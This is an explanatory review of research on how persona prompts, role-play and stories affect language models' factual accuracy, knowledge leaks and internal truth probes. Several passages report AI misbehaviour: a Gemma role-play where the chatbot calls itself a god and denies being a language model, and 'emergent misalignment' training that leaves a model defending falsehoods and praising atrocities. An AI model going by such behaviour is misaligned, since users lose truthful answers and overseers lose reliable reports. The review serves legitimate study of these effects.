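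In 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, net use averaged 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for speech the character could not hear. When Zhang asked the models, out of character, whether the character understood the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. Net use was still 68 points in the scenes they had judged correctly. One character denied understanding the speech and then revealed some of its content: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

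Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. Net use was 1 point or less for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and below 10 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These five still passed the information on in about 99% of replies when the character could understand it, so their low net use was not the result of always withholding it. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a net use of 26 points when the prompt listed only the languages the character spoke, but 3 points when Zhang let it reason for longer. Model size does not explain which models leaked, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked about as much as the smaller ones.

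Even the models that avoided using speech their character had not heard did so only in some formats. Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech was zero in one version of the test and 62 points after Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record. Changing four features of the prompt together raised net use from zero to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A good result with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well in a game that uses another.

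Zhang suggests the habit may come from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and mentions things the characters failed to notice. A model continuing such a scene tends to write as a narrator who can see everything. Consistent with this, the open-weight models leaked nearly as much when they wrote the character's line as the scene's author as when they played the character. When the companion asked what was said, net use for the two kinds of speech was 76 and 81 points when the models wrote as the author, and 82 and 87 when they played the character.

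Removing the information was again the reliable remedy. Zhang replaced each event that the character could not perceive with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Net use of the hidden information fell to zero, and the characters still reported what they were allowed to know.

### Ignorance in words but not in ratings

A leak can also affect a character's judgements without appearing in anything it says. Some companies and researchers use personas as simulated survey respondents, and a respondent who has never heard of a product should rate it accordingly. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told personas that they had never heard of certain obscure but real items, then asked whether they knew the items. Neither of the two models tested claimed to know an item in any of its 96 answers.

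The ratings came from a separate experiment with five models from OpenAI and Google. Lee and colleagues paired each real item with an invented name of similar form. Psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, was paired with "Psyllyer humb". Someone who knows neither should rate them about the same. When told that their persona had never heard of the item, the models rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference was positive in all five models and for 72 of the 88 items.

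This effect is small compared with the ratings from expert personas, who were free to use what they knew and rated items with good records at least 2.8 points above items with bad ones. The names are also a problem, because "psyllium husk" sounds more like a real product than "Psyllyer humb", and a person who had heard of neither might also prefer the real name. Lee and colleagues had no human respondents for comparison.

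On average, personas rated items with a bad record about the same as the items' twins. But they rated real household chemicals 0.57 points lower than their twins when asked about safety, and real companies 0.63 points higher when asked about buying from them. The chemicals result looks like leaked knowledge of a hazard, and the companies result looks more like a preference for names that sound real. Lee and colleagues grouped the questions this way only after seeing the overall average, so both interpretations are tentative.

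### Dead historical figures and American presidents

*Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of the opposite failure, in which a role damages answers it should leave alone. The researchers had four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, including Marilyn Monroe and Marie Curie. They asked each figure who the nth US president was, and who was president in particular years from 30 years before the figure's death to 30 years after it. Without a role, all four models answered every question correctly.

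Bai and colleagues expected a historical figure to answer questions about its own lifetime and decline those about later years. They used three measures. The abstention rate is the share of replies in which the character refuses or says it can't know. The answer rate is the share that name a president. Conditional accuracy is the share of correct answers among replies that do not abstain. The abstention and answer rates can add up to more than 100% because a character may abstain and name a president in the same reply. For example, Llama's Marie Curie said she didn't know who the president was, then asked her husband and reported that it was Joe Biden.

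Models playing historical figures rarely declined to answer questions about the years after the figures' deaths. Llama abstained on 18.7% of these questions, Claude on 9.6% and the other two models on under 3%. Abstentions rose gradually around the year of death. The answers are knowledge leaks if the figure is supposed to be speaking during their lifetime, but the prompt did not specify this, and Bai and colleagues accept that some users would prefer a Marilyn Monroe who can discuss the present.

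Accuracy also fell, to about 92% for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano, but only slightly for Claude. These figures cover questions about the periods before and after the character's death, so they don't show directly whether the role hurt answers about the character's lifetime. Accuracy also declined when the models played six living celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Tom Cruise, which suggests that it did, since these characters have no death date.

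The other result comes from a stricter prompt, which gave the year of death and instructed the model to decline questions about later events and answer earlier ones correctly. Llama's abstention rate on the later questions rose from 18.7% to 94.2%, but its conditional accuracy, which counts only the questions it answered, fell to 85.5%. The year questions covered equal spans before and after the death, so if Llama answered most of the earlier ones, as instructed, the later ones made up only about 6% of the answers scored. Even if all of those were wrong, they could not account for an error rate of 14.5%. Most of the mistakes must have been ordinary errors about years when the character was alive. Accuracy also fell under the stricter prompt in the other three models, by 7 to 14 points.

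Accuracy dropped much more in a test on the release dates of artworks, but that result is harder to interpret. The test asked questions like "Was this work released in this year?" Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0% without a role to 38.6% with one, and Gemma's fell from 93.0% to 81.8%. Llama was not just guessing, since guessing would score about 50%. A figure who died before a work appeared might naturally say no, which would be an in-character falsehood. The study's project page, *concept incongruence* (2025), reports that Gemma also lost more than 10 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. That is better evidence of damage, since common sense depends much less on when someone lived.

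Bai and colleagues think role-play disturbs the model's internal representation of time. They trained a simple regression to predict the year of an event from the model's activations. For questions about presidents, the regression's typical error in Llama rose from 2.6 years without a role to 10.8 years with one. Their explanation fits the mistakes about presidents but not those about artworks, where the regression's typical error rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years while the model's accuracy fell by 46 points.

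All four models are now old, and three are small. The experiment shows that a historical role can cause ordinary errors, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in current models.

### Models that really do not know

Some researchers train models only on old text instead of asking a modern model to play a historical role. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English-language books, newspapers and other documents published before 1930. Its developers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts into old documents. *TimeCapsule* (2026) introduces a smaller model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875, and argues that present-day models inevitably bring later knowledge into historical roles. "Inevitably" is probably too strong, since GPT-5.5 seldom made mistakes about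 modern inventions in CHARM.

*Time Travel Engine* (2026) adjusts a modern model's internal activations to push it towards a past era. There is a trade-off between keeping what people of the period knew and suppressing what they could not have known, much as there was with the stricter prompt for the dead historical figures.

If Talkie cannot say who walked on the Moon, the information was probably missing from its training data. A modern model playing someone from 1920 may give the same reply even though the answer is stored in its weights. Because the reply alone does not distinguish the two cases, Sturgeon and colleagues examined activations as well as answers when they studied historical personas.

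## Do stories and role-play conversations change what a model says about the real world?

A persona prompt sets a role in a sentence or two, but people also write fiction with chatbots and act out scenes with them over many turns. A model can get real-world facts wrong in several ways in these conversations. It may put a false fact into a story it is writing, such as the wrong American president in a novel set in 1969. It may answer a plain question wrongly because a story came earlier in the conversation. Or, after playing a character for several turns, it may answer the question as that character.

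The evidence is more direct for role-play than for stories. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same questions with and without a preceding role-play conversation and reported its accuracy in both cases. For questions that follow a story, they reported only measurements of the model's internal activations. For facts inside a story, there seems to be no published experiment with matched questions.

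### After a role-play conversation

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They usually gave Gemma a finished script of a conversation, presented as though Gemma had spoken the chatbot's lines, and then asked their questions. In one script, taken from earlier research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, written by Google's Gemini model, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god.

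All the questions had yes-or-no answers. Some covered general facts ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?"), some were about the model ("Are you a large language model?"), and some were about the topic of the conversation. The researchers had a language model write the questions and then rewrite each one to have the opposite answer, and they removed unclear cases by hand. This balances the yes and no answers, so a model that starts answering yes to everything scores only 50%.

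| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model itself | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

On general facts, the framing effect was −4 percentage points after either conversation. On questions about chakras it was −77.8 points, and the model got every question wrong. If the model had lost its knowledge of the subject and were guessing, it would have been right about half the time, so it must have had a reliable way of picking the false answers. These are in-character falsehoods, the answers expected from a chatbot that has been promoting chakras. Only the small drop on general facts suggests ordinary errors.

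The percentages could come from as few as nine chakra questions, so the starting figure of 77.8% is imprecise. The 0% figure is more reliable, because random guessing would get all nine wrong only about once in 500 attempts. The fall in accuracy on questions about the model itself, from 90.0% to 63.3%, probably also comes from the role, because a character that claims to be a god has a reason to deny being a language model.

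The consciousness questions are a weaker test of accuracy because philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine could be conscious. One question is "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences, and the scoring treats a denial as the factual answer. Gemma's fall from 86.4% to 36.4% therefore shows that its answers changed, but not necessarily that they became less accurate. Models may also have no firm answer to begin with. Qwen3 14B, another open model, scored 52.2% on these questions with no earlier conversation, no better than chance. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra script partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

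### Separating truth from the expected answer

The main purpose of the experiment was to see what happens inside the model. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma each question followed by "Yes" and, separately, by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed that word. They then trained a truth probe on general questions to tell true answers from false ones. The probe gives each answer a score, φ, which is higher when the activations look more like those for true answers. For a set of questions qᵢ with true answers aᵢ⁺ and false answers aᵢ⁻, the factuality margin is

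margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

The question about sound in a vacuum adds 5 to the margin if "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2. If the scores swap, it subtracts 5. A negative total therefore means the probe scores the false answers as more factual overall than the true ones.

A probe like this could be tracking the answer the model is supposed to give rather than the true one. Developers train chatbots to answer truthfully, so the two are nearly always the same. To separate them, Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. They added two examples, including one in which the model says the Earth is bigger than the Sun. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell to 11.8%, as the game required, and the margin turned negative. The game doesn't change any facts, and a model needs the right answers to reverse them so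 consistently. The probe had therefore been tracking something closer to the expected answer.

The researchers then trained a new probe on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelled by what is actually true. The new probe therefore had to rely on a pattern that stays the same when the model's behaviour is reversed. They used this probe in the rest of their main experiments.

Even so, the margin for chakra questions had turned negative by the end of the chakra conversation, as did the margin for consciousness questions in the other script. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. A probe that passes the opposite-day test can therefore still fail on the subject of a role-play. Steering the model by its activations was also unreliable. Pushing the activations in a particular direction normally makes Gemma more likely to say yes, but after the chakra conversation,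 the same push made it more likely to say no to questions about chakras.

Two further results suggest that the shift comes from the role the model is playing, not from a lasting change in what it knows. In one script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In another test, the researchers ended the chakra conversation with an added exchange in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved much of the way back towards the correct answers, though it stayed negative. Lost knowledge would be unlikely to return within one exchange. Lampinen and colleagues also favour the role-play explanation. One of them, Murray Shanahan, helped to develop the view of chatbots as role-players, but the quick changes in the margin are good evidence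 for it regardless of his views.

To check whether the internal shift depended on the scripted replies, the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and had Gemma generate its own replies. The shift was similar.

Larger models shifted more. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed somewhat less than the 27-billion version, and the 4-billion version hardly changed. The smallest model may simply be worse at following a long conversation, but the result gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear with size. The study's main weakness is its small number of conversations. Every script needs its own set of questions, so the accuracy results come from just two role-plays, both rather extreme. They show that a role-play can reverse a model's answers about the subject of the role-play, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

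### After a story

Lampinen and colleagues also tested two conversations in which the user asks for a story and the model supplies one. As before, the model under test had not written either story. One story, about a civilisation that lives inside the Sun, hardly changed the margin for questions related to it. The other, about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the one being tested, shifted the margin more, but still much less than the role-play conversations did.

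Their explanation is that a story makes the pretence explicit. When a model writes about people living inside the Sun, it is still an assistant responding to a request for fiction, and any later question is addressed to that assistant. In the chakra conversation, the model has made the false claims in its own voice, so a truthful answer would contradict them. The larger shift after the story about a conscious language model fits this explanation, because that story encourages the model to identify with the main character.

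The Sun story and the chakra conversation also differ in subject, which could explain the different results. A model may go along with false claims about chakras more easily than with claims about a city inside a star. The two items about conscious chatbots are a fairer comparison, but they are only one story and one conversation. A better test would have a character make false claims in a story and the model make the same claims in a conversation, then ask the same questions after each.

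The model's answers after a story probably stayed mostly correct, given how little the internal readings moved, but confirming this would require accuracy figures. This evidence suggests that it is safer to ask a medical question after requesting a short story about a guru than after an hour of role-play with the model as the guru.

### Facts inside a story

A fairly simple experiment could test the facts within fiction. A researcher could ask a model for stories set in 1969 in which a character names the American president, ask the same model directly who was president that year, and repeat this for many facts. The scoring would need to allow for alternate histories, where naming the wrong president may be deliberate.

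*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this question. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote about 2,000 news articles, turning each into a summary and a short story with an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a neighbour or a historian. The story prompt told the models not to invent facts. Because the prompts included the facts, the experiment tests whether models preserve facts, not whether they can recall them.

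Two models from the other companies then compared each version with the article, noted distortions, and judged whether the narrator's point of view justified each one. This is close to the distinction between an in-character falsehood and an ordinary error. For example, a victim may leave out something they could not have known, but no narrator's viewpoint justifies removing the person who committed a crime.

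The stories were much more likely than the summaries to obscure who had done what. In one kind of distortion, a sentence such as "The army burned the village" becomes "the village burned". In another, an article says that people died from shelling, but the retelling mentions shelling and deaths without connecting them. Unjustified distortions of these kinds were six to seven times as common in stories as in summaries. The judging models often disagreed, but both found a problem with responsibility or cause in 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries. When a distortion affected how responsible the perpetrator seemed, it made them seem less responsible about two times in three.

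The stories may have left out some actors and causes partly for lack of space, and not only because of the narrative form. They averaged 194 words, compared with 304 for the summaries. Among the figures on invented detail, 66% of the date and time expressions in the stories did not appear in the article, compared with 12% in the summaries. Most of this difference could come from the prompt, because it required every story to open with the year and month in a set format, and a typical story contained fewer than two such expressions.

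Park and colleagues also had a model check the stories claim by claim. It found no contradiction with the article in about 40% of them, which implies that the other 60% had at least one. Without the same figure for summaries, we can't tell how much the story framing contributed, and a first-person narrator may contradict a news report in harmless ways. The result does suggest that an instruction not to invent facts is weak protection against contradictions. The check also missed many distortions, because a story can leave out the culprit without contradicting the article. Of the stories on more serious subjects that passed the check, about a third distorted responsibility or cause, according to at least one judge.

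Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for a connection between invention and error inside two small open models. They had each model write short stories from sets of three words, with one version meant to be unconventional and the other straightforward. They used the average difference in activations between the versions as a "creativity" direction. Pushing the models in this direction during a trivia test lowered their accuracy, and pushing them the other way raised it. Suppressing some of the components that contributed most to creative stories also improved accuracy on two sets of factual questions, more than suppressing randomly chosen components did.

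These results suggest that the same parts of a model can support both imaginative writing and wrong answers. They provide less evidence about what happens when someone asks for a story, because the models answered the trivia questions outside any story while the researchers altered their activations directly. An ordinary request for fiction may have a much weaker effect. Both versions of the prompt also asked for a story, so the creativity direction separates unusual stories from ordinary ones rather than fiction from fact.

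Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied storytelling more directly in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, with mixed results. They identified features that become active in narrative text and removed them from two small models. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 2.5 to 2.8 points higher than when they removed the same number of random features. On FaithDial, which tests whether a model prefers replies that keep to the information supplied, one model lost 2.0 points and the other hardly changed. If storytelling features were a major cause of false statements, removing them should have helped more consistently.

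An older experiment offers limited evidence of how models treat the real world when they write fiction. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, asked four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and an early ChatGPT model, for stories in which a given conspiracy theory or fictional claim was true. The stories based on fictional claims all followed the same pattern. For example, unicorns do not exist until somebody goes deep into the jungle and finds one. Khatun and Brown regard this as a failure to imagine another world. It is mildly reassuring about accuracy, because the stories start from the real world and change one thing, but the researchers didn't check the other facts in them.

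### Details that nobody supplied

A model playing a character also has to improvise, because no prompt covers everything a user might ask. In *FURINA*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects reliability. Models played 20 characters in group scenes, half of them established and half invented for the test. GPT-4.1 compared each reply with one of its own and explained which was better. Another model then searched those explanations for complaints of hallucination, meaning false or made-up content. The researchers counted hallucinations in established characters' replies that drew on general knowledge and in invented characters' replies that had to fit the information in the prompt.

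The table shows results for established characters in English, with and without reasoning before each reply.

| Model | Role-play score | Role-play score with reasoning | Hallucination rate | Hallucination rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.5 | 17.0 | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.8 | 32.8 | 6.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4 | 37.6 | 6.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.8 | 42.0 | 3.7% | 3.9% |

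Reasoning improved the Qwen3 models' role-play but made them hallucinate more. Their hallucination rates also rose in Chinese and for invented characters, at all three sizes. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves role-play and increases hallucinations, but the results for Claude 4 Sonnet don't support such a general claim. Its hallucination rate barely changed for established characters in English, and fell from 4.5% to 2.4% for those in Chinese. The increase in hallucinations may therefore come from how Qwen3 was trained to reason.

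The paper also describes a broader trade-off, in which the models that play characters best tend to be less reliable. With established English characters, GPT-4o had a role-play score of 25.3 and a hallucination rate of 2.0%, while DeepSeek-R1 had a score of 45.5 and a rate of 8.0%. OpenAI's o3 was an exception, with both the highest score, 49.9, and the lowest rate, 1.9%. A model can therefore be good at both, though most of those tested, all from 2025 or earlier, were not.

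These rates don't measure the effect of framing, because the models did not also answer the same questions out of character. The "general knowledge" category also includes the lore of famous books, so placing Harry Potter in the wrong Hogwarts house counts as an error, as does a mistake about real history. The count also depends on what GPT-4.1 mentioned. A lively, detailed reply gives a judge more to object to than a cautious one, which could account for some of the trade-off without any difference in the models' knowledge.

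An experiment by Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) suggests that asking a second model about a detail can fail to reveal that the first one invented it. In *Shared Imagination*, 13 models wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts that do not exist, such as a made-up effect in physics, and marked one of the four options as correct. Other models then tried to answer. Random guessing would match the marked option about 25% of the time, but the models picked it 54% of the time. This rose to 86% when the model writing the question had first written a paragraph explaining the concept, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph.

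The wording of the options gave some clues. When the question's author had written a paragraph first, the option marked correct was often the longest. But always choosing the longest option would not have produced such high scores, and three researchers who tried a sample of the questions did much worse than the models. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models make things up in similar ways because they learned from similar text. The team found a weaker version of the same pattern with short stories. When models answered questions about a story they had never seen, such as what message was hidden in a locket, they agreed with the author 54% to 58% of the time.

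The models could often tell that a concept was invented, but as with GPT-5.5's Shakespeare, this did not stop them from answering. When the researchers showed them one of the explanatory paragraphs and asked whether the concept was real, the models frequently said no. But when the researchers added a fifth option to the questions, saying that the concept did not exist, the models chose it much less often.

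## Does the model still represent the truth while it speaks in character?

A model playing Charles Darwin may say that an invisible aether carries light, then give the correct physics as soon as the role ends. The model still has the knowledge, but it is unclear whether its activations mark the claim as false while it speaks in character, or whether the role changes what it treats as true. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by reading the activations and by testing how firmly the model holds to the character's false claims.

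### The persona hypothesis

Truth probes can work even though nobody labels the true sentences in a model's training text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested an explanation in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Reliable sources tend to share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model could learn to group them into a truthful persona and less reliable sources into an untruthful one. When it reads a question, it would infer which kind of source is likely to be answering and continue the text as that source would.

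One experiment tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. While Alpaca processed a question, a probe used the model's activations to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The probe was right up to about 70% of the time, and its predictions improved as Alpaca processed more of the question. Since Alpaca had not yet written an answer, the probe must have relied on something in the question, such as its style or a false assumption. Alpaca answered about 61% of the test questions untruthfully, so the probe was only modestly better than always predicting an untruthful answer.

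Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca, training it further on a small set of examples. Training on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions raised the share of truthful answers on the rest from 39% to 74%, and training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. The questions have little to do with one another. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help a model judge whether one day's weather reflects the climate, so the training must have changed something general. Part of the change may have been a habit of answering "no", which is often right because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On 83 misconceptions from another source, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. The evidence that training can give a model a generally untruthful voice is therefore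 stronger than the evidence that it can give it a truthful one.

For a more controlled test, the researchers trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they randomly chose one to count as true. Given 3 and 2, one author might write 5 and another 1. When some authors were reliable on every operator and others on none, the models extended an author's reliability or unreliability to an operator the author had never used in training. The models showed no clear pattern when each author was reliable on only some operators.

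These small models also seem to have computed both answers and then output the one that suited the author. At the equals sign, before the model had answered, probes could recover the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96%, whichever author was supposed to be writing. They could recover the result of an unrelated operation only 24% to 48% of the time. If large models do the same, a model playing a flat-earther still has the right answer available. But a four-layer network trained on arithmetic is very different from a chatbot, and "true" in this experiment meant only the interpretation that a group of authors shared.

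### Fifteen historical personas

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for the same separation in Llama 3.3 70B, a full-sized open model. They used ten historical figures, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, a language model wrote 120 false claims that people of the era believed and 120 matched false claims that they rejected.

They gave the model a role or a new outlook in five ways.

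| Method | What the model received |
|---|---|
| System prompt | A description of the character's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge |
| Examples in the prompt | Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name |
| Persona fine-tuning | Training on 300 questions answered in character |
| Open Character Training | Training to prefer the character's answers, then training on the model's own descriptions of itself |
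| Emergent misalignment | Training on bad medical advice, which led to broader harmful behaviour |

When asked for its name, birthplace or occupation, the model answered as the character 100% of the time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning. With 32 examples in the prompt, it did so only half the time. Training on the bad medical advice had a weaker effect on behaviour. Afterwards, 6% of the model's answers to open-ended questions were clearly misaligned, compared with none before.

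Raw probe scores are hard to compare across models, so Sturgeon and colleagues put them on a common scale:

calibrated score = (raw score − F) / (T − F)

The scale sets F, the average raw score of a set of known false statements, to 0 and T, the average for known true ones, to 1. If training moves a claim from 0.20 to 0.25, the shift is +0.05, or a twentieth of the distance from false to true. The scale does not measure confidence, so a score of 0.5 does not mean the model considers a claim 50% likely. Training can change which pattern of activations separates true from false, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model.

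With a system prompt alone, probe scores fell for every kind of statement, including true ones, but they fell least for false claims that the character would believe. Those claims ended up scoring 0.86 higher, in raw units, than the matched claims, and the gap was positive for all 15 personas. The role therefore affected the activations selectively, but the character's beliefs did not score like true statements.

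Examples in the prompt had a similar effect, though much of it was not specific to the character. When Llama was given a random mixture of facts about the other 14 personas, the gap was still about three quarters as large. Biographical text about the past may be enough to shift a model towards old beliefs in general. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a gap.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model acted as though the claims were true. In the challenge test, they wrote a false claim into the conversation as the model's own statement and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the answer still supported the claim. In the downstream-reasoning test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For example, after a claim about the aether, the user might ask how sunlight crosses empty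 space.

The persona-fine-tuned model defended 65% of the true claims that the character would have accepted, but only 14% of the false ones. Darwin believed both kinds, so he would have had no reason to treat them differently. The model often withdrew false claims while still speaking as the character, so its knowledge of modern science probably influenced what the character said. Probe scores for individual claims also fit this explanation. The model defended about 7% of false claims that scored one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above.

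### Training that goes deeper than a role

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed a method for giving a model a lasting character. A researcher writes a "constitution" of about ten statements in the character's voice. A teacher model reads the constitution and answers many questions in character, while the model being trained answers the same questions normally. Direct preference optimization then makes the teacher's answers more likely and the trained model's ordinary answers less likely.

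Next, the trained model generates 10,000 reflections on itself, such as an encyclopaedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. The researchers then train it on this writing, which makes the character harder to dislodge. In one test, the original Llama 3.1 8B wrote an ordinary reply, the user said "Tell me more," and the trained model continued. A classifier then tried to identify the intended character from the continuation. It scored 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.79 when the model had not been trained on its own writing.

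Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a constitution for each of their historical personas and applied this method to Llama 3.3 70B. They compared the method with persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment.

| Training | Reported probe shift | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
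| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe shifts measure different things, so they don't belong on one scale. For persona fine-tuning, +0.05 is the average rise in the scores of false claims that people of the era believed. These claims scored 0.43 after training, which implies that they started at about 0.38. True claims from the same era scored 0.86. Even before training, old scientific errors apparently scored closer to true claims than ordinary falsehoods did.

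For Open Character Training, +0.124 is the rise for the era's false beliefs minus the rise for the matched claims. The researchers measured it at layer 30 of 80, which is a doubtful choice because the original truth probe did no better than chance between layers 24 and 30 when they tested it on ordinary true and false statements in chat format. The probe still worked well at layer 56, where the shift was +0.201 for Open Character Training and −0.029 for persona fine-tuning. The difference between the two methods is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

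The exact size of the shift is uncertain. The shift from Open Character Training at layer 56 was only about +0.04 when measured with the original model's probe instead of a new one. Keeping that probe's direction but recalculating its true and false averages gave +0.39. All these estimates are positive, so there was some shift, but the largest is about ten times the smallest.

The figures for emergent misalignment come from claims unrelated to Darwin or his era. The shift of +0.28 averages two categories, denials of historical atrocities (+0.29) and praise for the people responsible (+0.27). The 56% comes from 390 false statements in 13 categories, which also include the claims that shoplifting is smart and that Paris is the capital of Germany. Averaging the reported shifts for all 13 categories gives about +0.11, close to the +0.124 for Open Character Training. There is therefore good evidence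 that emergent misalignment changes how a model represents the truth more than character training does for claims about atrocities, but not for false claims in general.

Refitting the probe doesn't seem to have caused the shift on atrocities, because the original model's probe gave even larger shifts (+0.48 for denials and +0.56 for praise). Longer training probably doesn't explain it either. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace in character, the same number as in the medical-advice training. The resulting model defended 3% of her era's false beliefs, while the misaligned model defended 46% of its false claims in the matched test. This comparison used one character and ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how Open Character Training would perform with the same amount of data.

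High scores on the challenge test also don't necessarily show that a model believes the claims it defends. The misaligned model defended false statements of every kind, including harmless ones, but only 35% of true statements. Both results would fit a model that has learned to prefer wrong answers, because defending a falsehood and abandoning a truth each produce a wrong answer.

Open Character Training is meant to keep a model in character under pressure, and the tested model also had the persona's system prompt. A good actor playing Darwin would defend the aether against a mild objection but give up a claim that Darwin rejected. The trained model behaved much like this, defending 62% of the era's false beliefs but only 13.5% of the matched claims. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, as the role would require. Either a changed belief or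 a more stubborn performance could explain this behaviour, so the case for a changed belief depends largely on the probe.

The smaller Qwen model showed the same order, with probe shifts of +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15.

### What the probe may be tracking

Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text. This matters a great deal for historical beliefs. Many Victorian books discuss the aether, so training a model to write like a Victorian could make claims about the aether more likely in its text without changing what it would treat as correct.

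The truth probe might also have been merely detecting which claims the character would endorse. A separate probe distinguished the era's false beliefs from the matched claims with 95% accuracy, but it used a pattern of activations almost unrelated to the truth probe's. Removing the separate probe's pattern from Llama's activations left 61% of the shift from Open Character Training. The truth probe was therefore measuring more than the character's endorsement, but it could still have been responding to how plausible the claims were.

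*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested three kinds of probe on four models and found that even surrounding text with no bearing on whether a sentence was true noticeably changed the score the probes gave it. A system prompt about Victorian England could therefore change probe scores somewhat, whatever the model knows.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied the same Llama model and showed that a probe's results depend heavily on the examples used to train it. A probe trained on facts about the world could also tell true statements about fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", from false ones. A model may therefore represent truth within a story much as it represents truth about the real world. When a probe gives the aether a higher score while the model plays Darwin, the model may be representing the aether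 as true for Darwin.

The factual probe nearly stopped working when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues measured how often a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes trained on other kinds of truth scored about 0.55. A probe trained on examples from every setting, including this one, worked well, so the activations still contained the information that the narrower probes had failed to detect.

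A probe may find the truth in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. In a smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along a direction that separated true from false in every setting. This slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth usually strengthened it. The general direction may therefore help researchers detect truth but have little effect on how the model chooses its answers.

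### Why conversations seem to give the opposite result

Lampinen and colleagues found that probe readings on the subject of a role-play could reverse during a conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues found small changes under prompts and persona fine-tuning. These results seem to conflict, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Historical personas | Role-play conversations |
|---|---|---|
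| Model | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B | Mainly Gemma 3 27B |
| Context | A character description, facts about a life, or training | Several turns in which the model has already argued for the claims |
| What the probe reads | The end of a statement made by the user | The word "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer |
| What the probe trained on | Plain true and false statements | Yes-or-no questions, some under an instruction to give opposite answers |

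The most important difference is probably what the model has already said in the context. When a system prompt tells the model that it is Darwin, the model hasn't yet said anything about the aether. In the chakra conversation, it had already made the false claims in its own voice. The readings shifted much less after stories, where the model had not made false claims in its own voice.

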